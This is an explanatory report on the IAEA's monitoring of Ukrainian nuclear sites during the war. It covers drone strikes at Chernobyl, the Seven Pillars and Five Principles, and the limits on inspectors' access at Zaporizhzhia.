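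On 27 April, IAEA experts measured radiation at the trenches, about ten centimetres and one metre above the ground. The IAEA reported levels between 0.2 and 0.75 microsieverts an hour, three to five times the level on a nearby road. A soldier who spent all five weeks at the highest of these levels would have received about 0.6 millisieverts from the ground, roughly a thousandth of the dose that causes radiation sickness.

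These measurements make the more dramatic stories unlikely but do not rule them out. The experts could measure only a restricted area, and readings taken above the ground do not measure contaminated dust that soldiers may have breathed in or swallowed while digging there. The team took environmental samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, for analysis.

The team found no significant damage to the spent-fuel pool. The damage was mainly to monitoring equipment. Ukraine reported that intruders had wrecked the site's radiation laboratories and stolen or broken their instruments, and that looters had ransacked another laboratory in Chernobyl town. A damaged server had stopped the automatic transmission of radiation data. The IAEA brought radiation detectors, protective clothing and spectrometers, which identify radioactive substances. An IAEA official told Nuclear Engineering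 International that the staff could start using the equipment within minutes.

Repairs to the rest of the site went slowly. Five weeks after the Russian withdrawal, Ukraine reported that several facilities still could not operate normally because spare parts were hard to deliver and too few staff could reach the site safely (IAEA, *Update 74*, 2022).

A second team, of seven IAEA staff, visited from 30 May to 4 June. According to the IAEA, they inspected the main facilities for spent fuel and radioactive waste and trained workers to use the new monitoring equipment. The IAEA's September report to the Board said the team also identified a supply problem. Chernobyl needs cement and special containers to treat its waste, and its only supplier was in Slavutych, which the war had made hard to reach. On 6 June, the international monitoring system that the IAEA uses began receiving Chernobyl's radiation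 readings again. They had been missing since the day of the invasion.

### The drone strike on the New Safe Confinement

In January 2023 the IAEA began keeping rotating teams at Chernobyl and at the three working nuclear plants under Ukrainian control. The Chernobyl experts live on the site, visit its facilities and report to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Because Ukraine controls Chernobyl, they can work there without Russia's permission.

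The IAEA announced on 14 February 2025 that its team had heard an explosion at 1.50 a.m. that day and then, from their dormitory rooms, seen smoke and fire. Ukraine told the team that a drone had hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the ruins of Unit 4. Ukraine and the EBRD blame Russia. The Kremlin denied responsibility, and the IAEA did not name the attacker.

Fire had also spread into the layers of the arch's cladding, which was a bigger problem than the flames. Firefighters worked around the clock in freezing weather to reach it. Two weeks after the strike, they were still trying to put out smouldering material, according to the IAEA.

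Radiation levels stayed normal throughout, but the strike damaged the arch's inner and outer shells, lifting equipment, ventilation and power supply. In December 2025, the IAEA reported that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including the ability to confine radioactive material. Its load-bearing structure and monitoring systems were intact, according to h.ua, a Ukrainian news site.

Radiation levels can stay normal even when the confinement has failed, because the arch matters most if something disturbs the ruins, such as the collapse of part of the old sarcophagus. Nothing like that has happened since the strike, so the damage has not yet led to a release, but it leaves less protection against one.

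The arch itself may also deteriorate, because its steel will corrode if moisture keeps getting in through the damaged cladding. *G7 pledges 260 million euros to repair Chornobyl's shield* (Mukhina, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the repair, before corrosion sets in.

The IAEA assesses the damage, but the EBRD raises the money and organises the work. Ukraine and the EBRD agreed in April 2026 to spend €30 million on the first stage. The bank hopes to start the main repairs in 2028 and expects them to take about two years, h.ua reported. At a conference in Paris on 9 November 2026, 14 countries and international organisations pledged €303 million, according to the EBRD (2026). This is about 60 per cent of the €500 million the bank expects to need, though the final cost will become clear only as engineers work out the details. So far there have been only temporary repairs and early engineering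 work.

### The drone strike on the spent-fuel store

Early on 7 June 2026, a drone hit the Centralised Spent Fuel Storage Facility, the Exclusion Zone's dry-cask store for fuel from Ukraine's other nuclear plants. The facility, which has room for 16,530 fuel assemblies, had received its operating licence only the month before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits Chernobyl used fuel facility* (2026).

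The drone struck the building where workers receive fuel containers. Velshi (2026) says in *Statement by Rumina Velshi, Energoatom Supervisory Board Chair* that it blew out the main stairwell and the southern facade and destroyed the office that IAEA inspectors used. The fire covered about 40 square metres. Nobody was hurt. The building held no spent fuel, but 50 casks of it stood a few hundred metres away.

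The IAEA's first statement that day relied on information from Ukraine, much as its updates had in 2022. According to the text published by CGTN (2026), Ukraine had informed the IAEA of the attack and said radiation levels were within limits, and the IAEA team would visit soon. By the next day, the team had been inside the site. Nuclear Engineering International's *Drone strikes Chornobyl* reports that the experts described damage to the facade, walls and staircase, and confirmed that radiation was normal.

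The team did not say whose drone it was. Ukraine's security service had found pieces of it and identified it as a Geran-2, a type Russia uses, according to thepublic.info's *Strike on nuclear storage facility near Chernobyl*. Russia had made no public comment when The Express Tribune's *Russian drone hit nuclear-fuel storage facility near Chernobyl, Ukraine says* appeared. When asked why the IAEA would not assign blame, Grossi said the agency was not "a political commentator" and had to base its statements on its own verification.

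Ukraine's foreign minister announced that, at that week's Board meeting, 47 countries and the EU had condemned Russia for the attack, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA Board of Governors condemns Russian attacks on Ukraine's nuclear facilities*. The headline overstates this, because the condemnation came from a group of governments, not from the Board as a body.

The practical damage was to Ukraine's system for storing spent fuel. On 8 June, Grossi could not say when the facility could again take fuel from the working plants.

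### What changed once a team was there

Having a team at Chernobyl has mainly let the IAEA get information faster and more independently. In 2022, the Agency took its first radiation measurements at the site about two months after the Russian takeover. In June 2026, it had measurements after about a day. A team with hand-held meters could probably have resolved the argument over the February 2022 spikes in an afternoon by taking readings beside a few of the detectors.

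The comparison makes the team look somewhat better than it should, because Chernobyl is now under Ukrainian control. The phones work, the regulator can visit, and the operator publishes photographs of the damage, so the world would have learned of both drone strikes without the IAEA. The team adds confirmation from people who do not work for Ukraine. That confirmation matters most when Ukraine has an interest in the answer, as it did in March 2022, when its foreign minister warned of imminent leaks.

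An IAEA team would have been most useful during the occupation, but it would have depended on the Russian army for its movements and safety. The team could have seen how tired the staff were and perhaps pressed for an earlier shift change. It would not have made the spent fuel safer during the power cut, since the fuel was never at risk of overheating.

The team has not stopped the power cuts either. Chernobyl lost outside power on 26 February 2026 and again on 14 March, when a long disconnection forced it to use diesel generators, according to *UK statement on Ukraine to IAEA Board of Governors* (Farrey, 2026). *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions* (Cook, 2026) reports that dips in the grid's voltage in November started emergency generators at several facilities in the Exclusion Zone.

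There is also little sign that the team deters attacks. A drone hit the arch while IAEA staff were sleeping nearby, and another destroyed the Agency's own office. Some attackers may have held back because the experts were there, but no public evidence shows it. According to World Nuclear News, the IAEA reported in late November 2026 that there had been 91 drone alerts at Chernobyl and that drones had come within 100 metres of the spent-fuel store that a drone had hit in June.

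## What do the Seven Pillars and the Five Principles ask for?

The Seven Pillars are conditions that a nuclear site needs to stay safe during a war, such as working safety systems and electricity from the grid. The Five Principles are rules for the armies around Zaporizhzhia, such as not attacking the plant and not keeping artillery there. Grossi announced both lists. They are not treaties, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has signed them.

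The difference between the two lists is clearest on electricity, which both cover. The fourth pillar is that a site must have secure power from the grid, and the third principle is that nobody should put Zaporizhzhia's supply at risk. If an ice storm brought down the last power line, the plant would fail the pillar without any army having broken the principle. Anyone who fired a shell that landed beside the line would break the principle, even if the line was undamaged and the plant still met the pillar.

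### Where the pillars came from

Grossi presented the pillars to the Board on 2 March 2022. Russian troops already held Chernobyl, and Russia had told the IAEA the day before that it controlled the territory around Zaporizhzhia. *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* starts from three basic safety functions: containing radioactive material, controlling the reactor and cooling the fuel. It then lists seven conditions that these functions require in practice.

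The IAEA describes the pillars as aligned with its safety standards and security guidance. Each has a counterpart in the peacetime standards:

| Pillar | What the peacetime standards require |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores must remain physically intact | Barriers that confine radioactive material and can withstand outside hazards |
| 2. All safety and security systems must be fully functional at all times | Duplicate safety systems, with regular testing and maintenance |
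| 3. Operating staff must be able to do their safety and security work and make decisions without undue pressure | Enough qualified staff, with clear authority over safety |
| 4. Every site must have a secure power supply from the grid | A dependable grid connection, and emergency power on site in case it fails |
| 5. Supplies and transport to and from the site must not be interrupted | Arrangements for buying, checking and storing spare parts |
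| 6. Radiation monitoring on and off the site must be effective, as must emergency preparations | Permanent monitoring, and emergency plans that staff practise |
| 7. Communication with the regulator and others must be reliable | Regular contact between the operator and a regulator that can inspect the plant |

Most of these requirements come from two IAEA standards, one on designing nuclear power plants and one on running them. Others cover emergencies and regulators.

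Grossi's pillars condense the standards and leave out who is responsible for each duty, usually the operator, the regulator or the government. The omission is convenient at Zaporizhzhia, where two organisations claim to be the operator, but it leaves unclear who has to fix a problem. The shortened second pillar is also stricter than normal practice. Operators routinely take one set of safety equipment out of service for maintenance while the duplicates stand ready, so no plant has every system working "at all times".

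Grossi first hoped that the two governments would formally agree to the pillars. On 4 March, hours after Russian forces took Zaporizhzhia, he offered to travel to Chernobyl to secure commitments from both sides, according to the IAEA (2022). The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, backed his effort to negotiate an agreement in its *Statement on the IAEA Framework for the Safety and Security* (2022). No agreement followed, and the pillars instead became a standard for judging conditions at the plants. By 13 March, Grossi was already saying that staff conditions at both occupied plants contradicted the third pillar, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Situation at Zaporizhia, Chornobyl NPPs contrary to indispensable pillars* (2022).

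### The protection zone that neither side accepted

After his first visit to Zaporizhzhia, in September 2022, Grossi proposed a nuclear safety and security protection zone around the plant, mainly to stop the shelling of the site and its surroundings. He discussed the idea with Zelenskyy and Putin that October, and talks continued through the winter without a result.

Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, later told the Security Council that Ukraine could not negotiate and would not promise to stop shelling the plant, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency Director Outlines Five Principles*. Ukraine denied endangering the plant and wanted Russian forces to leave it. Its push for full demilitarisation of the area did not advance, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

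A zone needs a boundary and an agreement about whose troops may stay inside it. Ukraine had good reason to refuse a zone that left the Russian garrison in place, and Russia was unlikely to pull out of a plant it claimed to own. By March 2023, Grossi had moved away from the idea of a zone and was seeking a list of things that both armies should avoid doing, which would not require drawing a boundary.

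### The Security Council meeting of 30 May 2023

Grossi presented the result to the Security Council on 30 May 2023, after consulting the leaders of both countries. The Five Principles, as Grossi repeated them to the Board the following week, amount to this:

1. Nobody should attack the plant or attack from it. This applies in particular to the reactors, spent-fuel storage, other critical infrastructure and personnel.
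2. Nobody should use the plant to store or base heavy weapons, or soldiers who could carry out an attack from it. Heavy weapons here means multiple rocket launchers, artillery systems and munitions, and tanks.
3. Nobody should put the plant's off-site power at risk, and all efforts should go into keeping it available and secure.
4. All structures, systems and components essential to safe and secure operation should have protection from attack and sabotage.
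5. Nobody should do anything that undermines these principles.

Nebenzia told the Council that the proposals were in line with measures Russia had long been taking. He denied that anyone had launched attacks from the plant or placed heavy weapons there, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief outlines five principles to avert nuclear ‘catastrophe’ in Ukraine*. He also wanted the IAEA to condemn Ukraine openly for endangering the plant.

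Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, said of the principles only that his government took note of them. He told the Council that Russia kept about 500 military personnel and 50 heavy weapons at the plant, and had put munitions and explosives in the turbine buildings of Units 1, 2 and 4. Both ambassadors could tolerate the principles because each treated them mainly as a description of what the other side was doing wrong.

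Brazil asked each government to confirm to the IAEA that it intended to comply, which would have given Grossi a firmer commitment. The Council did not vote on the principles either. Grossi later noted that nobody had opposed them, and in January 2026 he told the Board that the warring parties supported both lists, according to the text published by the IAEA. That description is generous, because Ukraine had asked for a different list, and in July 2024 Russia voted against the General Assembly resolution that endorsed the pillars and principles and also called for Russia's withdrawal.

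### How the IAEA scores the pillars

When Grossi returned from Zaporizhzhia in September 2022, he gave each pillar a colour, or a mixture of two, from green for good to red for bad. Nuclear Engineering International reported his ratings and reasons. He gave physical integrity "a big red" because shells had hit the site more than once. He rated staffing partly red because Ukrainian operators were working alongside Russian soldiers and nuclear experts, and partly yellow because they had found a professional way to do so.

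In its later reports, the IAEA counts the compromised pillars instead of assigning colours. In September 2025, it assessed that six of the seven had been fully or partly compromised at Zaporizhzhia over the summer. The table shows its findings beside the earlier colours.

| Pillar | September 2022 | June–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical integrity | Red | Team saw no damage to reactors, fuel stores or waste stores |
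| 2. Safety and security systems | Yellow | No major new problems, but less maintenance than normal |
| 3. Staff | Red and yellow | Recruitment difficult, staff under stress |
| 4. Off-site power | Red and yellow | One of ten lines in use, one total loss of almost four hours |
| 5. Supplies | Yellow and green | Supplies came from Russia, some spare parts were slow to arrive |
| 6. Monitoring and emergencies | Green and red | Four off-site monitoring stations sent no data, emergency centre still a temporary one |
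| 7. Communications | Yellow | No official contact between the plant and the Ukrainian regulator |

The 2025 report gives the total but doesn't name the exception, which was probably physical integrity, the pillar with the worst colour rating three years earlier.

The count of compromised pillars can be misleading. Grossi gave no pillar an unqualified green rating in September 2022, so the later method would have counted all seven as at least partly compromised. By that count, the plant had improved by one pillar in three years. Over the same period, its communication with the regulator went from difficult to non-existent, and by July 2025 it had lost all off-site power nine times.

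The Agency's assessment of September 2026 was no better. It found some pillars fully or partly compromised at all five Ukrainian nuclear sites, according to the EU (2026). More of the radiation monitoring stations around Zaporizhzhia had stopped sending data, and the plant had lost all off-site power ten times in the roughly three months the report covered. After a drone explosion caused 20 casualties at a bus stop used by plant workers, Grossi told the Board in September that endangering them clearly violated the pillars, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). On 18 November he told the Board that the risks at Zaporizhzhia were still rising, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

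### What the scores do not measure

None of these scores measures how likely an accident is. In peacetime, engineers estimate that from how often each piece of equipment might fail and which combinations of failures would damage the fuel. The IAEA does not calculate this when it rates the pillars. It also publishes no weights for them, so a missing spare part and a total blackout can each add one to the count.

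In September 2022, Grossi gave physical integrity the worst rating, but he told reporters that the main danger was a loss of power, because the reactors themselves are very robust.

The scores also don't account for the fuel cooling over time. A blackout still compromises the fourth pillar, as it did in 2022, although operators now have much longer to respond. The scores are no more reliable for comparing sites. Khmelnytskyy, Rivne and South Ukraine, the three plants that still supply Ukraine with nuclear electricity, also had compromised pillars in 2026. Chernobyl had only three compromised pillars in the summer of 2025, despite the damage to its arch.

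Counting the pillars separately also hides how a problem under one can cause a problem under another. In 2025, slow deliveries of spare parts delayed the annual maintenance of Zaporizhzhia's emergency diesel generators, so a supply problem also affected a safety system.

The pillars work better as a checklist. Inspectors can use them to decide what to look at, and governments can use them to name a problem in words that most governments have already endorsed. The Board's resolution of March 2026 on attacks against the grid referred to the fourth pillar, according to Energoatom's *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution*. The findings on each pillar also help in judging whether the plant is fit to run. Grossi reported six compromised pillars in September 2025 and said in the same speech that none of the reactors could safely restart, according to Energoatom's *IAEA Head* (2025).

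### Can anyone check whether the armies comply?

When Grossi announced the principles, he promised that the IAEA team at Zaporizhzhia would monitor them and that he would report any violations publicly. Even without Russia's limits on its movements, the team could monitor some principles much more fully than others.

Attacks on the plant (principle 1) are often visible because they leave holes and debris. In April 2024, for example, Grossi told the Board that the plant had been directly attacked. Establishing who carried out an attack is much harder, and identifying attacks from the plant is harder still. The team has heard heavy gunfire inside the perimeter and found spent cartridges the next day, but it is not clear that soldiers shooting at an incoming drone are attacking anyone. It is also unclear how far from the plant the principle protects its workers. Grossi seems to take a broad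 view. After the plant's chief engineer was reported killed in July 2026, Grossi called it an attack on the plant and its management (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, 2026).

The team would have to search the whole site to confirm that it holds no heavy weapons (principle 2), although a single sighting would prove a violation. The team has seen none in the areas open to it. It has seen armoured personnel carriers and vehicles with mounted weapons, which the principle does not list. The rule on soldiers is looser, because it bars only those who "could be used for an attack from the plant". Russia says that its armed troops there are National Guard members and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Almost any armed soldier could take part in an attack, and the team cannot observe the soldiers' orders.

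Principle 3, on off-site power, is the easiest to monitor because everyone at the plant knows when the last line fails, but assigning fault is harder. The plant lost all off-site power on 4 July 2025 after debris from an intercepted drone fell at a substation and set off its automatic protection. The IAEA concluded that the event had undermined the principle, but it is hard to say whether the fault lies with the side that launched the drone, the side that shot it down, or both. No one can measure whether an army is making "all efforts" to protect a power line, either.

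The IAEA team can look at physical defences (principle 4), but it cannot confirm that they cover everything essential, including buried cooling-water channels. Sabotage is even harder to rule out, because a saboteur would hide the preparations. Principle 5 bans actions that undermine the other principles, which gives the team nothing separate to check.

The IAEA acknowledged in 2025 that it could not fully assess whether both sides were observing all five principles. According to the EU, the agency repeated this in its September 2026 report. An IAEA report of no violations may therefore mean only that its team saw none.

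### The missing demand for withdrawal

Kyslytsya argued in May 2023 that the principles left out the cause of the danger, the occupation. He wanted them to include the withdrawal of Russian troops and other personnel, guaranteed power from Ukrainian-held territory, and a humanitarian corridor for rotating staff. Several Council members agreed about withdrawal. Britain's ambassador said nobody could ensure the plant's safe operation while Russia controlled it, and described sandbagged fighting positions on the roofs of several reactor buildings.

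Grossi answered that the principles were a "minimum common denominator" between two governments with different approaches, and a step in the right direction. This is a reasonable defence, because the list needed Russia's acquiescence. Russia would certainly have rejected a list that included a demand to leave, and the Board had already made that demand without effect.

The omission still matters because banning only heavy weapons and soldiers who could attack implies that a lightly armed Russian garrison is acceptable. The third principle also doesn't specify which country's grid should supply the plant, so Russia could connect the plant to its own grid and claim to comply.

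The pillars are less open to this objection, even though they do not mention withdrawal either. The third requires that staff be able to make decisions "free of undue pressure", which is difficult when an occupying army controls the building. The EU made this point in 2022, stressing Grossi's statement that putting operators under a Russian commander contravened this pillar. It cited the pillar again in September 2026 when it called on Russia to release detained plant workers. Zaporizhzhia probably could not fully meet the third pillar unless the occupation ended.

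### The complaint about treating both sides alike

Grossi asked both Russia and Ukraine to observe the principles, although Russia had invaded Ukraine and seized the plant. Ukraine's supporters on the Council blamed only Russia. Russia, for its part, complains of bias against it. Its ambassador in Vienna urged Grossi in June 2026 to watch closely how his staff prepared their reports on Zaporizhzhia, according to RIA Novosti. In September, its Foreign Ministry called his latest report politically biased, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT.

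The Agency replies that an accident would harm people whatever their nationality, and that the principles are "to no one's detriment and to everyone's benefit". It also needs both armies to cooperate before its staff can reach the plant.

In practice, the rules do not restrict the two sides equally. The second principle, which bars stationing weapons such as rocket launchers at the plant, restricts only Russia, because Russia holds the plant. The ban on attacking the plant mainly restricts Ukraine. The rule protecting the plant's power supply restricts both, since either army can cut a power line. The wording is even-handed and does not assign blame for the danger to the plant. That may be sensible for a safety rule, but it gives Ukraine little reason to regard the list as settling its complaint.

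### Use in other conflicts

The pillars are not specific to Ukraine, and Grossi has applied them elsewhere. On 17 May 2026, a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed its backup diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt. Grossi told the Board that the strike had undermined several pillars and called on all parties to the conflict involving Iran to observe them, according to the IAEA (2026).

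The Five Principles would need more rewriting for Barakah. Their bans on attacking a plant or its power supply would suit it, but their rules against using the site as a military base address occupation by a foreign army, which Barakah has not experienced.

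## How did IAEA experts get into Zaporizhzhia, and what can they see there?

IAEA experts first reached Zaporizhzhia on 1 September 2022, six months after Russian forces seized the plant. Ukraine had feared that a visit would make the occupation look legitimate, and it then disagreed with Russia about the route. A small team has lived at the plant ever since. It regularly enters the reactor halls, control rooms and safety system rooms. The Russian side keeps it out of other places, including the western part of every turbine hall. Much of what the team reports about fuel stocks, spare parts and staff comes from the plant's managers.

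### Why it took six months

In early June 2022, Grossi announced he was preparing to lead a mission to Zaporizhzhia. Energoatom, the lawful operator, replied that Ukraine had not invited him and that he could come only once Ukraine controlled the plant again. It accused him of trying to get there by any means, which would legitimise the occupiers' presence.

Energoatom had reason to worry about a visit, because the IAEA would have to deal with the Russians controlling the plant, and Russia could present every meeting as a form of recognition. But keeping the IAEA away left it with conflicting information about how the plant was running and what damage it had suffered, according to a 2024 IAEA brochure about the Agency's first two years there. When shells hit the site in August, Russia and Ukraine blamed each other, and the Agency had nobody there to examine the damage.

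By then Ukraine itself was asking for a mission, provided the experts travelled through Ukrainian-held territory. Russia wanted them to come from its side. A Russian Foreign Ministry official argued that the road from Kyiv was too dangerous because it crossed the front line. The UN answered that it had the vehicles and security staff to support a mission from Kyiv if both governments agreed.

Experts who arrived through Russia or Crimea would be treating Russia as the authority that admits visitors to the plant, while traveling through Kyiv would acknowledge that Ukraine held that authority. Russia's safety argument served its own interests, but anyone coming from Kyiv would indeed have to cross an active front.

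French President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter with Putin by phone on 19 August. Macron's office said afterwards that Putin had dropped his demand for a route through Russia. The Kremlin was vaguer, promising the inspectors Russian assistance. On 25 August the power lines to the plant failed, which made the visit more urgent.

### The crossing of 1 September 2022

Grossi and 13 colleagues travelled to Kyiv at the end of August, met Zelenskyy and drove on to the city of Zaporizhzhia, on the Ukrainian side of the front. On the morning of the crossing, shells fell around Enerhodar and one of the plant's two working reactors shut down automatically. The convoy waited several hours before it could cross. Grossi later described machine-gun, artillery and mortar fire along the way.

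The experts had come to assess the damage, see whether the safety and security systems worked, examine the staff's working conditions and carry out urgent safeguards checks. They found damage close to the reactors, including to a building that holds fresh fuel and radioactive waste. They also found Russian army trucks parked inside the turbine halls of Units 1 and 2.

Grossi left after a few hours, and by 5 September all but two of the experts had left too. He had decided to keep people at the plant permanently so that the Agency could check the competing claims itself and, as the IAEA put it, help stabilise the situation. On the evening of the visit, Zelenskyy complained that he had not yet heard the Agency call for the plant's demilitarisation.

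### The team's routine

A rotation normally brings up to five people, who together cover nuclear safety, security and safeguards. They receive briefings and training beforehand and are meant to stay about five weeks, according to the IAEA.

Stays have become longer. The Agency counted 22 rotations in its first two years at the plant. Kommersant's *На Запорожской АЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (2026) reports that four specialists from the 37th group started work on 20 November 2026. If both sources number rotations the same way, the 15 rotations in between took more than 26 months, or nearly eight weeks each.

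Most of the team's work consists of walkdowns, which are inspections on foot. In its first two years, the team made more than 75 walkdowns of the reactor buildings, 75 of the turbine buildings and 125 of the main control rooms, or about one control room visit every six days. It made over 350 more at other places, such as the switchyards, the diesel generators and the roofs of the reactor buildings.

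The IAEA brochure also reports more than 8,000 person-days of staff work at Zaporizhzhia. Teams of five could have worked only about 3,700 in two years, so the figure cannot be right for Zaporizhzhia alone and probably covers all five Ukrainian nuclear sites.

The team watches the plant's scheduled tests of its emergency diesel generators. These tests provide some of the team's best evidence, because the results would be hard to fake in front of engineers. The IAEA reported that in the summer of 2025 every generator tested started and supplied power within the required time.

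Other checks reveal less. The team visited all six control rooms several times that summer and found at least three authorised people in each. The visits confirmed that the posts were filled, but could not show how well the operators were trained. The team also followed maintenance on the safety systems of four reactors, each with three parallel sets of safety equipment.

The experts measure radiation themselves with a detector carried in a backpack. It often cannot get a satellite position inside the perimeter, so they take readings at a series of fixed points instead. The plant's own monitoring stations no longer send data automatically to the Ukrainian regulator. The team receives the stations' readings several times a week and passes them to the IAEA's international database.

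The IAEA team gets some of its access through the Russian regulator, Rostekhnadzor. Bellona (2026), a Norwegian environmental group that monitors Rosatom, reports that by Russia's count the team took part in 31 of Rostekhnadzor's 77 inspections and other checks at the plant between mid-February and early June 2026. Joining these checks lets the team see more of the plant, but it also lets Russia present Rostekhnadzor as a regulator the IAEA works with, although the Agency's governing bodies recognise only Ukraine's regulator.

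Zaporizhzhia is the IAEA's largest commitment among five Ukrainian sites, where the Agency had up to 14 staff in total at any one time in the summer of 2025. By 29 August it had sent 217 missions to the sites, involving 176 people and 474 person-months of work, according to the IAEA. Three months earlier the totals had been 196 missions and 169 people, so the next 21 missions added only seven new people. Some staff had gone more than 12 times. Experienced staff are better placed to notice changes, but the operation relies on them so heavily that it would suffer if they stopped volunteering or fell ill.

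### From a walkdown to the Board

An incident in June 2025 shows how an observation reaches the public. On Friday 27 June, drones reportedly damaged several vehicles near the plant's cooling pond, about 600 metres from the nearest reactor. The plant informed the team, which visited the site on Monday. The next day, the IAEA's *Update 299* (2025) reported that the experts had seen burnt grass and other vegetation. It cited the plant as saying that a crashed drone had caused the fire and that six drones had taken part.

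Grossi also described this visit in his 1 September report to the Board. According to the report, the team saw one truck and the burnt vegetation from a distance, but could not get close enough to inspect any drone debris or assess the damage to the truck. The team therefore confirmed that there had been a fire, but not what caused it.

The public updates appear about once a week. *Update 299* came out on 1 July 2025, and by the end of June 2026 the Agency had reached number 356, according to Bellona. The Agency sends its longer reports to the Board roughly every three months, and they are for official use only until the Board releases them. In 2025 the Board released the June and September reports about ten days after their date of issue.

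Both kinds of document distinguish what the team observed from what the plant told it. In the summer of 2026, for example, the team watched workers raise the water level in the spent-fuel pools of all six units, which gives operators more time before the water could boil if cooling fails. For information on diesel deliveries, the team relied on the plant, which said that the last one had been in March and that fighting had delayed the next, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

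It has become harder for the team to communicate with IAEA headquarters in Vienna. In the summer of 2025 the experts could no longer call through a widely used encrypted service, although it still worked elsewhere in Ukraine, and satellite phones were unreliable. Ordinary internet connections normally worked, so reports still got through, but the experts had fewer ways to speak privately.

### The places closed to the team

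The table lists the main restrictions, most of them taken from the IAEA report of September 2025. The latest dates for the turbine halls are from the Board report of June 2026, as summarised by Bellona.

| Place | When the team could not enter | What the IAEA cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Western part of the turbine halls, all six units | Refusals in September 2024, all summer 2025, and 21 February to 1 June 2026 | Whether anything there could endanger the plant |
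| Central warehouse, outside the site | From 31 July 2024, still closed in August 2025 | Whether the plant has all the spare parts it needs, and whether they fit |
| 150/330 kV switchyard | All summer 2025 | The condition of the equipment for the backup power lines |
| Isolation gate of the cooling pond | All summer 2025 | The condition of the gate |
| Training centre | July 2025, after a reported drone attack | The extent of the damage |

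The turbines have stood idle since 2022, but the turbine halls still matter because they adjoin the reactor buildings. A plant's safety case describes what each building contains and shows that the reactors would survive a fire or an explosion there. If soldiers have brought in fuel or ammunition, that analysis no longer holds. The IAEA team has walked through all six halls except the parts closed to it, so it cannot confirm or refute Ukraine's 2023 allegation that Russia keeps explosives in three of the halls.

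The experts know that soldiers use the closed areas, because armed troops have stopped the experts from entering. In 2025, the IAEA complained that nobody had given it a sound safety or security reason for the restriction. The June 2026 report attributed the restriction, which remained in place, to an assessment by Russian security personnel, according to Bellona.

A drone reportedly struck the turbine building of Unit 6 on 30 May 2026. The team inspected the outside the next morning and saw damage to a metal access hatch, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'*. UNN's *IAEA records damage to the exterior of the ZNPP turbine hall* reports that the experts asked to see the interior and that, during the inspection, they were ordered to take cover from nearby drones and gunfire. The Dutch nuclear regulator's *ANVS: IAEA keeps eye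 on nuclear safety in Ukraine* (2026) later said that inspectors had gained access to the building and found no increase in radiation. This could mean that they went inside or only inspected the exterior. In either case, normal radiation levels would not show whether weapons were stored there.

The team can see the parts that have reached the site's warehouses, but not everything held in reserve. Staff told the experts that new parts go first to a warehouse outside the site for acceptance checks, and then to stores on the site. On 3 July 2025 the team visited the mechanical and electrical stores, saw a range of parts, some newly arrived, and asked for the results of the plant's stock audits. Without seeing the central warehouse, the IAEA cannot tell whether a repair is delayed because a part is late or because the plant cannot obtain it.

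The plant has also kept the team out of its diesel store, according to Ukrinform's *Russians deny IAEA team access to spare parts warehouse*. The lack of access matters more during a blackout, when the generators can run only as long as the fuel lasts. In August 2025 the plant told the team that it had enough for about 20 days. During the blackout of November 2026 the Agency estimated that the supply would last more than ten days with two generators running, World Nuclear News reported. If the team cannot inspect the tanks, the accuracy of such estimates depends on the plant's figures.

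Restricted access to a switchyard, where power lines connect to the plant through switches and transformers, limits what the IAEA knows about outside power. The team visits the yard for the four 750 kV lines, but in 2025 it could not visit the yard for the six 330 kV lines, although it had inspected a 330 kV yard after shelling earlier in the war. The plant told the team that the equipment for one 330 kV line, Ferosplavna-1, worked. The equipment for the other five was damaged at the start of the war, and the plant said it did not know the equipment's current condition.

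The same yard can receive electricity from the Russian grid through 150 kV lines. The plant said it regularly tested this arrangement. When the team asked about plans to connect the plant to the Russian grid if its existing lines failed, managers either said the plans were confidential or said they had no information. The IAEA therefore could not judge how many of the damaged lines crews might restore, or how much a Russian connection would help in an emergency.

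The team's access to damaged places has varied. After a fire in one of the plant's cooling towers in August 2024, the team asked repeatedly to go inside the tower but got in only when Grossi came to the plant, Bellona (2024) reported. In September, after a reported drone attack, the plant let the team into a transport workshop four kilometres away, where the experts saw a hole in the roof and two slightly damaged trucks, according to the IAEA.

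No simple motive explains these decisions. Russia has an interest in showing the IAEA damage that it blames on Ukraine, which could explain the workshop visit. But in July 2025 the plant reported that three drones had hit its training centre, then refused to let the team see it. Local commanders may have worried about safety or about what else the visitors would notice. The team has also had trouble getting access to new construction. In August 2025 the plant told the team that workers had finished a dam to hold water in the channel that feeds the plant. Grossi called access to the dam "essential" for assessing the supply of cooling water, according to the IAEA's *Update 311*.

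### Conversations with the staff

The experts talk to plant workers about staffing, training and the state of the equipment. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that they could often do so, but that security personnel had sometimes prevented open discussion. According to Bellona, the June 2026 report said that in some cases the presence of security personnel alone had made employees less willing to speak freely. Workers have good reason to be careful, since Russia has detained some of their colleagues.

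Without frank conversations with staff, the IAEA cannot fully assess whether they have the right qualifications and training, or how any shortage would affect safety. Its experts can count the people in a control room, but operators are unlikely to admit in front of a guard that they are exhausted or that a newcomer does not know the equipment.

The June 2026 report, using figures from the plant, put the workforce at about 5,000, including 600 contractors, and called staffing relatively stable over two years. But Bellona noted that Russia's own circulars to IAEA member states show a 12 per cent fall in fifteen months, from 4,966 employees in February 2025 to 4,376 in May 2026.

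The two sets of numbers may be compatible, because adding the 600 contractors to Russia's latest figure gives almost exactly 5,000. Contractors may therefore have replaced some of the employees who left. The jobs those employees did matter much more for safety than the total headcount, since a reactor in cold shutdown needs fewer turbine mechanics but still needs experienced control-room operators.

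### Getting the team in and out

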